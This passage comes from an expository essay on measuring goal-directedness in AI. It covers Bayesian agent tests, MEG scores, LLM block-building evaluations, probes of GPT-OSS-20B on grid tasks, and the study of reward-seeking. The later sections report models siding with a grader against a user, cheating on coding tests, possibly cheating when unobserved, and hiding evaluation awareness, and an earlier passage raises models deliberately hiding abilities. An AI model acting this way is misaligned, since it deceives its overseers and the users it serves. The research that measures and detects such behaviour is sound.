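A set of possible agents gives them a probability M_g in the same way. Orseau and colleagues treat the two groups as equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = ½M_g / (½M_g + ½M_d) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

If the observed behavior has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the agents and 1 in a million under the devices, the probability that the system is an agent is 100/101, or about 99%.

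Orseau and colleagues' test system is a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. If the triangle is a device, its move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it: a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, deterministic rules. Orseau and colleagues also allow noisy rules and average over all of them. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it always makes the same move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second visit and 3/6 on the third. Five identical moves in the same situation therefore have a probability of 1/56, compared with 1/1,024 if the triangle moved at random.

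An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. The map of the grid determines the best moves toward each balloon, and at each step the agent makes a best move toward its chosen balloon with probability 1 − ε. The error rate ε is unknown, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. If there is a single best move at each step, an agent with that goal makes ten best moves in a row with probability 1/11. A particular ten-move sequence with one mistake has probability 1/330, still far more than the one in a million that random movement would give.

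The table shows how well each group predicted six trajectories. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| What the triangle does | Devices | Agents | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
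| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes course for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

These results mostly match what people would say, but some depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. For the triangle that changes course, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent, but they become about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device, even though the triangle's moves are the same.

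The random triangle has a 92% probability of being a device, but only because the devices predict its moves slightly less badly than the agents do. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63, which is better than either group.

Enlarging either set of hypotheses creates other problems. If the devices include every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, some of them will work out the best moves toward a goal. Any agent can then also be described as a device with some extra code. If the extra code takes k bits, the odds in favor of an agent can never exceed 2ᵏ, however long the observer watches. Enlarging the set of agents instead makes it easier for a device to pass as one. McGregor and colleagues point out that their theorem about deterministic policies is a challenge for this kind of test, because with no limit on goals and environments, any deterministic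 device could pass for an agent. The test can tell agents from devices largely because it considers only four goals on a known map.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that compares a goal's predictions with random guessing rather than with a set of devices. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. The proposed goal gives the mouse a utility of 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

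To score the mouse, we need to know what this goal predicts. Requiring perfect play would be too strict, because a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible, so that the prediction contains no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. In this example, these policies have the form

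p(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. A β of 0 means that it moves at random, and a very large β means that it almost never makes a mistake.

The score uses whichever β predicts the mouse best. Here that is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives the correct probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. (Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The paper labels the best-fitting policy with 0.8, but that is the probability of going toward the cheese.)

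| Chance of going toward the cheese | Best β | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always takes it, because β can be negative and a mouse that reliably does the worst thing for a goal is as predictable as one that reliably does the best. This is another case of reward functions of opposite sign fitting the same policy. A high score shows that the mouse's behavior depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse likes it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. The cheese-avoiding mouse would then score −0.69.

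Fitting β also removes the sensitivity to the scale of the utilities that affected the robot's noisy planner. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the predicted chance of going toward the cheese from 88% to 98%, so a mouse that always takes the cheese would seem more goal-directed. When β is fitted, doubling the utilities halves the best value of β, so the score stays the same.

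The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. One choice between two moves allows a score of at most 0.69, but ten allow up to 6.9, so scores from mazes of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

### Which goals to consider

An observer often doesn't know which goal to test. MEG can then search a set of goals for the one that best predicts the behavior, but someone has to decide what the goals may be about.

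A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is zero. But if the candidate goals include moving left for its own sake, it scores 0.69, as much as a mouse that never misses the cheese. With a rich enough set of goals about its own actions, any deterministic system gets the maximum score. The same problem arises when Ben is assigned a reward of 1 for whatever he does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They add that we would learn little from scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs.

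Leaving out actions doesn't guarantee that the search will find the goal that shaped the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent has to cross a grid of four rows and ten columns, from one top corner to the other, without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square toward the cliff. They calculated optimal policies for a goal of one square and for larger goal regions, then scored each policy against its own reward function. The score was 37.8 for the single square but only 16.8 to 18.9 for the two largest regions, because a larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched over goals that a small neural network could represent, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4.

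The search did better on the large regions because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the region. A goal of reaching only the squares in that part predicts its moves better than the reward function that produced the policy. The search can also miss good candidates. For the single square, its best score was 34.3, below the true reward function's 37.8.

Goal-directedness scores don't easily separate means from ends. Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only by affecting where the mouse and the cheese end up. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the mouse's score for these final positions is at least as high as its score for getting the cheese. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to be where cheese is.

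The scores also depend on which situations come up. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them into different parts of a maze. A high score in one environment also doesn't guarantee that the same goal will predict behavior in another, as the CoinRun agent showed. Bellot and colleagues proved that whether an observer can rule out choices in a new environment depends partly on how common its conditions were in the old one. In their medical example, suppose treatment 1 works for 80% of the training patients who had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, and treatment 0 works for 20% of them. If 90% of all training patients had that blood pressure, a system that knows its training environment and maximizes health will not choose treatment 0 for the new patients, but if only 40% had it, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

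### Objections to the score

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze without cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any mouse could. They argue that, under the definition, any agent is therefore goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

This would be a serious problem for a test based only on whether behavior was optimal. But the mouse's MEG score is zero, as MacDermott and colleagues proved it must be whenever a system can't affect the outcome in question. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to move at random, which predicts the mouse's movements no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in this maze, so every behavior is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is correct, but it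 is only a minor problem if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because movements in a maze with no cheese to find don't provide that evidence.

A goal-directedness score of zero seems wrong for a hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze. The observer could add cheese and watch again, or calculate the score as if there might be cheese around the next corner, which is presumably what the mouse expects. The second approach gives the mouse credit for searching, but it makes the score depend on what the observer thinks the mouse believes.

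In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model its situation. If the goal is only to end up in the black hole, all policies again have the same expected utility, so the score is zero. But if the model also records how long the mouse takes to fall in, a mouse that hurries toward the hole could have a positive score for getting there quickly. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the model matters, though this is an ordinary choice about which outcomes to record.

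Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that seems to want cheese may want this piece, or any cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 95% of the time when it is on the left and 65% of the time when it is on the right. It gets the cheese 80% of the time overall, so it scores 0.19 for cheese. If the candidate goals can value cheese on the left more than cheese on the right, the mouse's score rises to 0.27. Adding detail can never lower the best score, because the simpler goals remain available, so the score alone gives no reason to stop adding it.

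An observer could penalize complicated goals, but would then have to choose a measure of complexity and the size of the penalty. New experiments, such as swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, can rule out some candidate goals but, as with the tennis match, not every finer variant. A score therefore always depends on which candidate goals the observer considers. A short list is enough for many purposes. For example, keeping mice out of the kitchen doesn't require knowing whether they prefer mozzarella to cheddar.

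Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy. They argue that the calculation soon becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. If the second mouse's policy is known, the observer can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate the score as before. This makes the problem well defined, but the first mouse's score may change with a different rival.

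### Comparing a model with its own abilities

A mouse may also get a low score because it can't smell well, however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate wanting from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

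GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

A score of 1 means a model makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well the model can measure, they also had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair 17 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 cm and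 the model 16.35 cm, the model's score would be (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75.

In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The fourth task is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used three, four and five blocks, 30 random seeds for each task and subtask, and 10,000 simulations to estimate how well each model could do given its abilities.

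Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when they also had to choose which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

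Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

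Some of the shortfalls were small. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It concludes that the test is nearly saturated and would need tasks that current models do badly on to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

More recent models still differ in how well they apply their abilities. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models' benchmark results with their performance as customer-service agents for a bank. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven measures of basic ability, including knowledge and reasoning, but did worse on all seven measures of how well it carried out the bank tasks. It scored 39.7 for choosing the right action, while Claude scored 58.4. Guo and colleagues don't describe this as a difference in goal-directedness. They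 predict each model's performance from that of other model families, so a model that does worse than its benchmark results would suggest may still have done its best.

Low scores on Everitt and colleagues' test can also have more than one explanation. A model might not realize how the subtasks fit together, although judging from the logs, the models nearly always did. It might also have other goals, and the test only measures how far it pursues the one in its prompt. For example, training may have taught it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times.

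High scores can mislead too, because the estimate of a model's ability comes from its behavior. If a model were as careless when measuring was its only task as it was when measuring was part of a longer task, it would seem bad at measuring and could score 1 with little effort. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but might not be true of a model that deliberately hides its abilities.

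### What each score depends on

All three scores can be written as

score = F(π, E, G, ρ),

where π is the policy, E is a model of the environment, G is a set of candidate goals and ρ is a model of imperfect rationality.

| Measure | Environment E | Candidate goals G | Imperfect rationality ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent or device | The map of the grid | Reaching one of four balloons | Errors at an unknown rate ε |
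| MEG | How moves lead to outcomes | Utilities for chosen outcomes | The most random policy at each level of success |
| Everitt and colleagues | The block-building tasks | The goal in the prompt | Limits estimated from subtasks |

The function F for the first measure also includes the set of devices and the equal starting odds. Since that measure uses a single trajectory, a system that acts partly at random can get different results on different runs. Averaging over the trajectories that the policy would produce removes this variation.

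Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency requires choices like these, including where to draw the line between a system and its surroundings. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A map of the real maze is a better choice than a map of some other maze, and a set of goals that predicts behavior in new mazes is better than one that doesn't. A measurement also isn't subjective just because it depends on a choice. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but observers who agree on which one to measure will get the same answer.

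Once E, G and ρ are fixed, the score depends only on the system's policy π, so it is a behavioral property. A lookup table copied from a language model would get the same score as the model. This holds even for Everitt and colleagues' measure, because they estimate a model's abilities from how it behaves on the subtasks, not from unused capacities such as the good memory of the driver who tosses a coin at every exit.

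MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to goals that concern a network's own hidden activity. That version would not be behavioral, because hidden activity is not part of the network's input-output behavior.

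## What internal states add for a language model crossing a grid

A network's internal activity might help researchers decide between goals that fit its behavior equally well. Raghu Arghal and colleagues investigate this possibility in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using a language model that crosses a small grid to reach a goal square. Researchers can read the internal activity of this model, GPT-OSS-20B, because OpenAI published its weights in 2025.

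### The model's moves

The model receives the grid as text, with # for a wall, an underscore for open space, A for the model's position and G for the goal. Its instructions are to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model reasons briefly, chooses one move (up, down, left or right) and then receives the updated grid. It always sees every square, so hidden information can't explain a wrong move.

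Arghal and colleagues used grids with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and six densities of wall, from open space to a maze with no loops. They generated ten random grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. They used a search algorithm to find the shortest paths and counted a move as optimal if it began one. The share of optimal moves averaged 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and it fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

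The open grids rule out a goal like the CoinRun agent's, because a model whose only goal was to go right would do badly whenever G was on its left. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. But this test could miss a directional bias. If G is on the left as often as on the right to begin with, reflecting the grids helps a model biased to the right on half of them and hurts it on the other half, so its average stays the same.

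The model's mistakes in mazes are weaker evidence about its goals, since it may just be bad at mazes. Arghal and colleagues also ran it at a low reasoning setting, because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning about large or dense grids.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one layout, a locked door blocks the way to G, so the model has to fetch the key first. In another, there is no door, so the key is useless. A third has two equally short paths to G with a useless key on one of them, and they compared this layout with the same grid without the key.

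| Layout | Picked up the key | Reached G | Optimal moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Two paths, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Two paths, no key | | 75.5% | 74.3% |

In the layout with no door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves took it toward the key, compared with about half if those moves had been in random directions. But only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. On the grid with two paths, choosing a path at random would pick up the key 50% of the time. A fairer comparison would be how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it, which the paper doesn't report. With about 100 runs of each kind, the drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% could easily be chance.

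Several goal claims fit these figures:

- The model wants only to reach G, but the key sometimes disrupts its planning.
- It wants to reach G and also has a weaker desire for keys.
- It wants only to reach G, but sometimes believes that it will need the key.
- It wants to do whatever the prompt's writer seems to have in mind. The prompt for these grids explains keys and doors at length, even when there is no door, so the writer seems to care about keys.

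Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction to reach G. That could explain why the key attracts the model, but it leaves open whether the model likes keys, thinks it needs one, or just gets distracted.

The claim about a weaker desire can match how often the model takes the key's path, but the match is no evidence for the claim, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages. Suppose the model chooses like the noisy planner that left the hall 73% of the time. If having the key is worth 0.72, the model takes the key's path 67.3% of the time when both paths are equally short. If the extra steps needed to fetch the key in the other layout subtract 2.31 from that value, the model fetches it 17% of the time.

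Researchers could distinguish between some of these claims with new prompts that omit the paragraph about doors, state that the key does nothing, or lengthen the detour. These tests don't require looking inside the model, because its policy already includes its responses to such prompts.

### What the probes recovered

GPT-OSS-20B's activity at each token is a list of 2,880 numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Arghal and colleagues recorded these numbers at three tokens just before the model starts to reason and at three just after it finishes. They trained a probe to predict, from the recorded activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every square produces a map.

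A small neural network used as a probe got about 70% of squares right, peaking at 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. It found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but also labeled neighboring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls.

A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, classified 39.1% of squares correctly on the 11-by-11 grids. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the probe's design may explain the result better. A linear probe that receives the model's activity and a square's coordinates side by side can only divide the grid into a few straight-edged regions, at most one for each label, so it would fail on scattered walls even if the model stored every wall in the simplest possible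 way.

The map is evidence about what the model represents, but it doesn't rule out any of the goal claims about the key. A model instructed to avoid G would need much the same map. The probes also had no label for keys, and Arghal and colleagues trained them on grids without keys.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A stricter baseline is 3.1%, which someone who knew only that G was below and to the right could achieve on an open grid by tossing a coin between "down" and "right" at each step.

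A plan several moves long would count against the claim that the model picks each move by reflex, with no further aim. These figures are only modest evidence against that claim. They also can't show why the model plans to reach G, since it would make the same plan whether its goal was to be at G or to obey the prompt.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from 75% to 60%. The probes became better at predicting the next few moves, but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid to the choice of the next action. This account of how the model works is plausible, but it is compatible with all the claims about the model's goals, because an agent with any goal needs a map less once it has chosen its next step.

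### When the map and the grid disagree

The maps may be more useful for explaining mistakes. When a model takes a wrong turn, an observer can't tell from that move whether the model lacks the goal of reaching G or is mistaken about where things are. This is Chisholm's difficulty again. A probe that revealed the model's beliefs would help the observer work out its goal.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the optimal moves on both the real grid and each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal on a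 fairly open grid, so even a random move would often be optimal on an inaccurate map.

The model's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded maps, the opposite of what we would expect if the maps were its beliefs. The reported rates imply that on 7-by-7 grids, about 9% of moves were right only on the real grid and about 1% were right only on the decoded map. On 15-by-15 grids, each kind made up about 13%. The moves probably fit the real grid better because the model can refer back to the grid's text throughout its reasoning, so it doesn't have to rely on whatever summary the probe finds at three tokens.

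Arghal and colleagues explain this differently. To calculate the best moves, they used only the most likely square for the model and for the goal, which discarded the uncertainty in the map. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the model's moves fit the decoded maps better than they fit the real grid. But allowing more candidates also gives any move more chances to count as right, so the fit would improve somewhat even for a model that ignored the map.

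### Changing the activity

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to illustrate this problem. Researchers trained this language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and a probe recovered the state of the board from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probe could have extracted the list of moves from the activity and computed the board from them. The researchers therefore edited the activity to change the encoded state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

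A similar edit could move G in GPT-OSS-20B's activity without changing the text. If the model then headed for the new location, the state that the probe reads would be guiding its moves, as internalists typically require. Such edits might also help explain why the model fetches useless keys. Suppose researchers found and suppressed the activity that represents a locked door. The model should stop fetching keys if it did so because it mistakenly expected a door, but continue if getting keys is itself a goal. The result would not be part of the model's input-output function, because the edit is not an input. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about one.

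Arghal and colleagues intervened with a different method, activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of A or G, so that no move was optimal in both. Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, as long as they copied the activity at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer.

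Replacing all the activity at the grid's tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, and replacing the activity just before the answer is much like giving it a different answer. Neither result shows whether the model uses the map that the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between the representations and the behavior.

### Training a detector of goal-directedness

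Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier to detect goal-directedness in general instead of looking for a map or a plan. Their measure resembles Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. Imagine two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

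G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

If each method produces half of the policies, Bayes' rule gives G(π) = c / (1 − c), where c is the probability that π came from a reward function. For example, if c is 0.8, G is 4. A classifier can learn to estimate c from examples. In a stricter version, Xu and Rivera compare policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, with policies for ordinary reward functions. They expect sparse rewards to favor policies that look further ahead.

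The language model experiment used sparse training signals in place of sparse rewards. The researchers trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token, and others from only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the one-token and every-token copies.

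The classifier evidently detects some effect of training, but that effect is probably not goal-directedness. The loss on one random token, averaged over many random choices, equals the loss on all the tokens. Sparse training therefore pushes a model toward the same target as dense training, but with more noise.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no firm way to check whether their classifiers measure goal-directedness. They also warn against assuming that a particular kind of training produces goal-directed models, since that is the hypothesis they want to test. In one check, they altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy for a simple taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but classifiers that examined the policies rated the altered ones about as goal-directed as the originals.

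### Whether internal evidence is enough

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding concepts inside a network isn't enough to identify its goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An observer who knows the complete proposition still needs to know the system's attitude to it, because the system might believe that a war has started or might have a war as its goal. Chalmers proposes that researchers work toward "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

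In these terms, the grid probes found contents that look like beliefs, such as "G is near the top right corner", but they didn't identify an attitude of wanting to be there. Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activity, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A standing desire for keys might not show up in the network's activity on a grid without a key.

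Chalmers connects this project with a philosophical debate from the 1970s about how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behavior, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the stranger, including internal ones. If two systems have the same input-output function, Davidson's interpreter has no basis for ascribing different goals to them, but Lewis's might. A probe could at most help Davidson's interpreter predict behavior faster.

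Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for internal representation. Desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Coding agents that plan, write and test software over many steps behave as if they had desires. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and small changes in wording can make a language model behave very differently. A single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain this variation. If GPT-OSS-20B had that goal, it might head for G to follow the prompt's instructions, and for the key because so much of the prompt is about keys.

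Friedman and Duede extend their doubts about internal access from beliefs to desires, and suspect that identifying desires may not even require it. On one account they discuss, desires affect what a system attends to, which reasons it considers and what it takes to be good, as well as what it does. They compare looking for desires inside a model with trying to discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. The structure of feathers makes little sense until someone notices that birds fly. They recommend observing models across many prompts, tools and conversation histories, and using "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

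The grid experiments support part of the case for studying goals through behavior. Arghal and colleagues watched the model's moves and found that it was drawn to a useless key, which probes with no label for keys would have missed. A stricter test of whether the model likes keys would tell it that the key does nothing and place the key at the end of a long detour. If the model still fetched the key, a mistaken belief about doors would be a poor explanation. However, observing behavior in more contexts cannot distinguish between goals that fit the model's entire policy.

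### The reach of current methods

Large interpretability teams now focus less on explaining networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now favors research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Google DeepMind's team described a similar, earlier change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

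*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator, made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

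This comes closer to a thought log than a map of squares does, because the descriptions can include attitudes as well as contents. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. If one described GPT-OSS-20B as wanting the key, researchers would still have to change the underlying activity and see whether the model stopped fetching it.

Lindsey expects such tools to matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

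## Telling whether a model wants its grader's approval

Coding models learn largely from automatic graders. The model writes a program, a grader runs tests on it, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If a model trained this way fixes a user's bug, it may want to help the user, or it may want a high grade. Whenever the grader rewards helping the user, either goal would lead the model to write the same program.

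A reward-seeker is a model that works out what its grader would reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this behavior from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. In a well-known case of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game spun around instead of racing. The agent wasn't a reward-seeker, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker might notice that it could cheat on the tests, reason that graders would probably catch it, and write an honest program. Its designers get what they wanted, but the model would probably cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

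The CoinRun researchers separated two goals by moving the coin. The equivalent here is a task where the grader rewards one answer and the user wants another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

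Prompts like this are unreliable because the model may recognize that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so anyone who scored only its choice would have misread its motive. The model's written reasoning is also unreliable. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

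### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes before the test begins. They use synthetic document finetuning, further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a falsehood as true. They might train one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies then do the same coding tasks.

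According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the documents describe what graders, users or leaders want. They never describe how an AI system behaves, because a model might simply imitate that behavior. In one, an invented transcript of a staff meeting, a speaker explains that OpenAI's leadership regards double quotation marks as a commitment. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens.

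If G is the grader, D is the other party, f is a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f is its opposite, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D wants ¬f − rate of f when G wants ¬f and D wants f.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with the user, and zero for one that uses comprehensions regardless of what either wants.

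The documents need two opposed parties because telling a model what one party prefers can change what it believes about another. A model that only wants to help might read that graders like comprehensions and infer that users do too. In a preliminary experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European Union law favors comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

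To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy sided most with the party it had learned to please, and the grader-pleasing copy favored the grader over the user by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the two disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy's training rather than the measurement, because gpt-oss-120b leaned toward the grader to begin with and the training did move it toward the user. That is plausible, but the check is a weaker test of the method if an unexpected result can be blamed on the model's training instead.

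They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had learned cheating less thoroughly than gpt-oss-120b.

### Later versions of o3

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It involved four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions.

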